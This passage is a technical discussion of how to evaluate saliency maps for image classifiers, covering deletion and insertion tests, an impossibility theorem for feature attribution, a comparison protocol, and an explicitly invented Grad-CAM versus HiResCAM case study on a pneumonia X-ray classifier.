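The test of an explanation $e$ uses a distribution $\nu$ to sample comparisons $\omega$ between the original input and altered versions of it. The rule $\ell$ scores how the network's output $s$ responds, and $\mathcal{A}$ combines the scores, usually by averaging.

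Deletion and insertion differ in $\ell$ as well as in the comparisons. Deletion tests whether the prediction depends on the marked region, and insertion tests whether that region is enough to produce it. In the earlier example of two interchangeable patches, a map that marks only one of them marks a region that is enough, but the prediction doesn't depend on that region because the other patch can replace it.

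Which claim matters depends on how people will use the explanation. Shanklin and colleagues discuss the notices in which US lenders must give the main reasons for refusing credit. The law and the purpose of these notices help determine what lenders have to claim in their explanations.

This accounts for many conflicts between deletion and insertion. It is less helpful when filling with noise and filling with blur give different winners in the same deletion test. Shanklin and colleagues leave open whether the choice of filling is part of the claim or a source of measurement error. Their form also covers only tests based on a fixed network's output, not comparisons of hidden activations.

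### What complete and linear maps can't reveal

A map may not answer the user's question even if it meets its formal requirements. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove this for methods that are complete and linear, such as Integrated Gradients and SHAP. A method is complete if its scores sum to the change in output from the baseline. Linear means that if the output is a sum of separate functions of each pixel, each pixel gets the score it would get from its own function alone.

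Suppose a pixel has the value 0.8, the baseline is 0, and the pixel's own function is $|x-0.4|$. The function equals 0.4 at both values, so the pixel's score must be 0, yet making the pixel slightly brighter raises the output. The score is also 0 if the function is $-|x-0.4|$, where the same change lowers the output, or a constant, where it has no effect. A user therefore can't tell from a score of 0 whether the output responds to the pixel, or in which direction.

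The theorem generalises this. Suppose someone uses the scores to decide between two possible ways that the output might respond to a pixel. Sensitivity and specificity are the probabilities of deciding correctly in each of the two cases, for the least favourable network. For every decision rule based only on the scores,

$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity}$$

A coin toss achieves 0.5 for both, so no rule can guarantee a better trade-off than guessing.

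The proof needs two assumptions. First, the baseline must include values outside the range that the question is about, as a black baseline does for a bright pixel. Second, the possible networks must include functions with either behaviour inside that range and a suitable piecewise linear shape outside it. Moderately large ReLU networks satisfy this.

Training may never produce the functions in the proof, so the theorem doesn't show that the scores are useless for any particular trained network. Bilodeau and colleagues also tested networks trained on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10. They used each method's scores to predict whether making a pixel brighter or darker would raise the output more, and whether the output was unusually sensitive to the pixel. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to guessing, but so were input gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME, which the theorem doesn't cover.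 A single pixel usually has little effect on the output, so the experiment is weak evidence about maps of larger regions.

Their alternative is to ask the network directly. If the output can change at most $L$ times as fast as the pixel, $n$ random changes of up to $\delta$ detect an effect of at least $\varepsilon$ with a probability of at least

$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{2\varepsilon}{L\delta}\right)^n$$

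With $L=1$, $\delta=0.05$ and $\varepsilon=0.01$, five changes give 92%. For ten pixels that can change together, Bilodeau and colleagues estimate that exceeding 90% takes about 20,000 runs. Direct testing is therefore practical for checking a specific suspicion but not for searching a whole picture. In that case, a saliency map can still suggest what to test.

### A protocol for comparing methods

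1. State the claim that the map should support, and choose tests of that claim, because deletion and insertion answer different questions. If the question is about one known region, change that region and run the network instead.
2. Fix the network, the class, the treatment of signs, the normalisation and all test settings before looking at any results. Otherwise the choice of settings can decide the winner. Use the same trained network for every method, because maps can differ between retrained copies for good reasons. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that no ranking of strongly correlated features can be faithful, stable and complete, because equally good models can rank those features differently. Neighbouring pixels are usually strongly correlated.
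3. Include a random map and an edge detector. If either does as well as the real methods, the test isn't measuring what the network uses. Give the random map the same resolution as the others, since many tests favour smooth maps.
4. Run the removal test with two masking operators that have different weaknesses, in both MoRF and LeRF order. A constant colour leaves visible gaps, while interpolation can restore the evidence. A lead that survives both is less likely to come from the filling.
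5. Add an activation test, a test with a known answer and the weight randomisation test. The activation test can detect a map that gets a good removal score through a different internal route. The known-answer test can show directly that a map is wrong. Weight randomisation is a cheap way to find methods that ignore what the network has learned, so it makes sense to run it first.
6. Measure stability under ordinary noise and under an attack, because a map can withstand one and not the other. Report how much the class probability changed, and preferably the hidden activations too. A map should change if the network's reasoning did.
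7. Give a confidence interval for the difference between methods and the share of pictures on which each one wins. The interval shows whether an average lead could be due to chance. The share shows how much that lead is worth for a single picture.
8. Report each result separately, including the conflicts, as Sarpong and Commey also recommend. An average can turn two clear but opposite results into a tie.

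### Software

Quantus, an open-source library, covers much of this protocol. Its tests fall into six categories: faithfulness, robustness, localisation, complexity, randomisation and axiomatic. Hedström and colleagues used it to compute all ten scores in their study, including pixel flipping, maximum sensitivity, the local Lipschitz estimate and weight randomisation.

Captum, a PyTorch library, is mainly for producing saliency maps, and Wickstrøm and colleagues used it for LRP, input gradients and Kernel SHAP. It also has functions for infidelity and maximum sensitivity. Evaluators will probably have to write their own code for the activation test and the planted evidence. They should report the library versions and every setting, including any left at its default.

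### An invented comparison of Grad-CAM and HiResCAM

The breast MRI study *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* shows why a single test isn't enough to compare Grad-CAM and HiResCAM. On deletion with attention masking, Grad-CAM did clearly better, with a 95% interval of 0.314–0.358 against 0.390–0.444 for HiResCAM. With black patches, the intervals overlapped, at 0.338–0.356 for Grad-CAM and 0.351–0.366 for HiResCAM. These intervals treat the methods separately, although both explain the same images. An interval for the difference on each image would be more informative, because it removes the variation that affects both methods equally.

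Suppose a hospital wants to know whether its pneumonia classifier, a VGG16, relies on the scanner label in the corner of some X-rays. The claim to test is that the predicted probability of pneumonia depends on the region the saliency map marks. The proof that HiResCAM is exact doesn't cover VGG16.

For the known-answer test, the hospital trains two more VGG16 networks. The first has to use a planted label because nothing else in its training pictures predicts the class. In the second network's training pictures, the same label appears equally often in both classes, and the hospital confirms that removing the label hardly changes this network's output. A good map should mark the label for the first network but not for the second. All the numbers in the table are invented.

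| Test | Grad-CAM | HiResCAM | Edge detector | Random map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeRF–MoRF gap, interpolation | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.08 | 0.00 |
| LeRF–MoRF gap, lowest intensity | 0.24 | 0.29 | 0.10 | 0.00 |
| Marks the label when the network uses it | 71% | 94% | 60% | 2% |
| Marks the label when the network ignores it | 12% | 4% | 60% | 2% |
| Insertion score kept with the original channels off | 39% | 37% | – | – |
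| Rank correlation after randomising all weights | 0.06 | 0.04 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Average map change under faint noise | 0.20 | 0.33 | 0.05 | – |
| Largest map change under attack | 0.80 | 0.95 | 0.15 | – |

Both methods pass the randomisation test, and both lose most of their insertion score when the original channels are off, so neither seems to be exploiting a different route. The removal tests conflict. With interpolation, Grad-CAM leads by 0.04. If the difference has a standard deviation of 0.20 over 500 pictures, its 95% interval is

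$$0.04 \pm 1.96 \times \frac{0.20}{\sqrt{500}}$$

or about 0.022 to 0.058. The lead is unlikely to be chance, but if the differences are normally distributed, HiResCAM still does better on about 42% of the pictures. With the lowest intensity as the filling, HiResCAM has an equally clear lead of 0.05. Averaging the two gaps would give 0.275 and 0.28, which looks like a tie.

The planted-label test is closest to the hospital's question, and HiResCAM does better on it both when the network uses the label and when it doesn't. The edge detector shows why both conditions are necessary, because it finds the label fairly often, but no more often when the network uses it than when it doesn't. Grad-CAM's maps are more stable, but that is little help if they miss the label in 29% of the pictures. For this network and this purpose, the hospital should choose HiResCAM.

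Several results would change that conclusion. If HiResCAM marked the label just as often when the network did not use it, its 94% would be no better evidence than the edge detector's 60%. If its lead disappeared with a fainter label, the hospital would have no reason to prefer it for faint artefacts. If faint noise moved HiResCAM's top region off the label while the probability and the hidden activations stayed the same, a single map would be too unreliable to act on. The choice wouldn't matter if the hospital switched to a standard ResNet, because the two methods give the same map at its last convolutional layer.

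Whichever method the hospital chooses, when a map marks the corner of a real X-ray, the hospital should cover the label there with background from a similar X-ray and repeat this with several backgrounds. If the predicted probability of pneumonia stays the same each time, the map was probably wrong about that X-ray, even if the method did well in the comparison.
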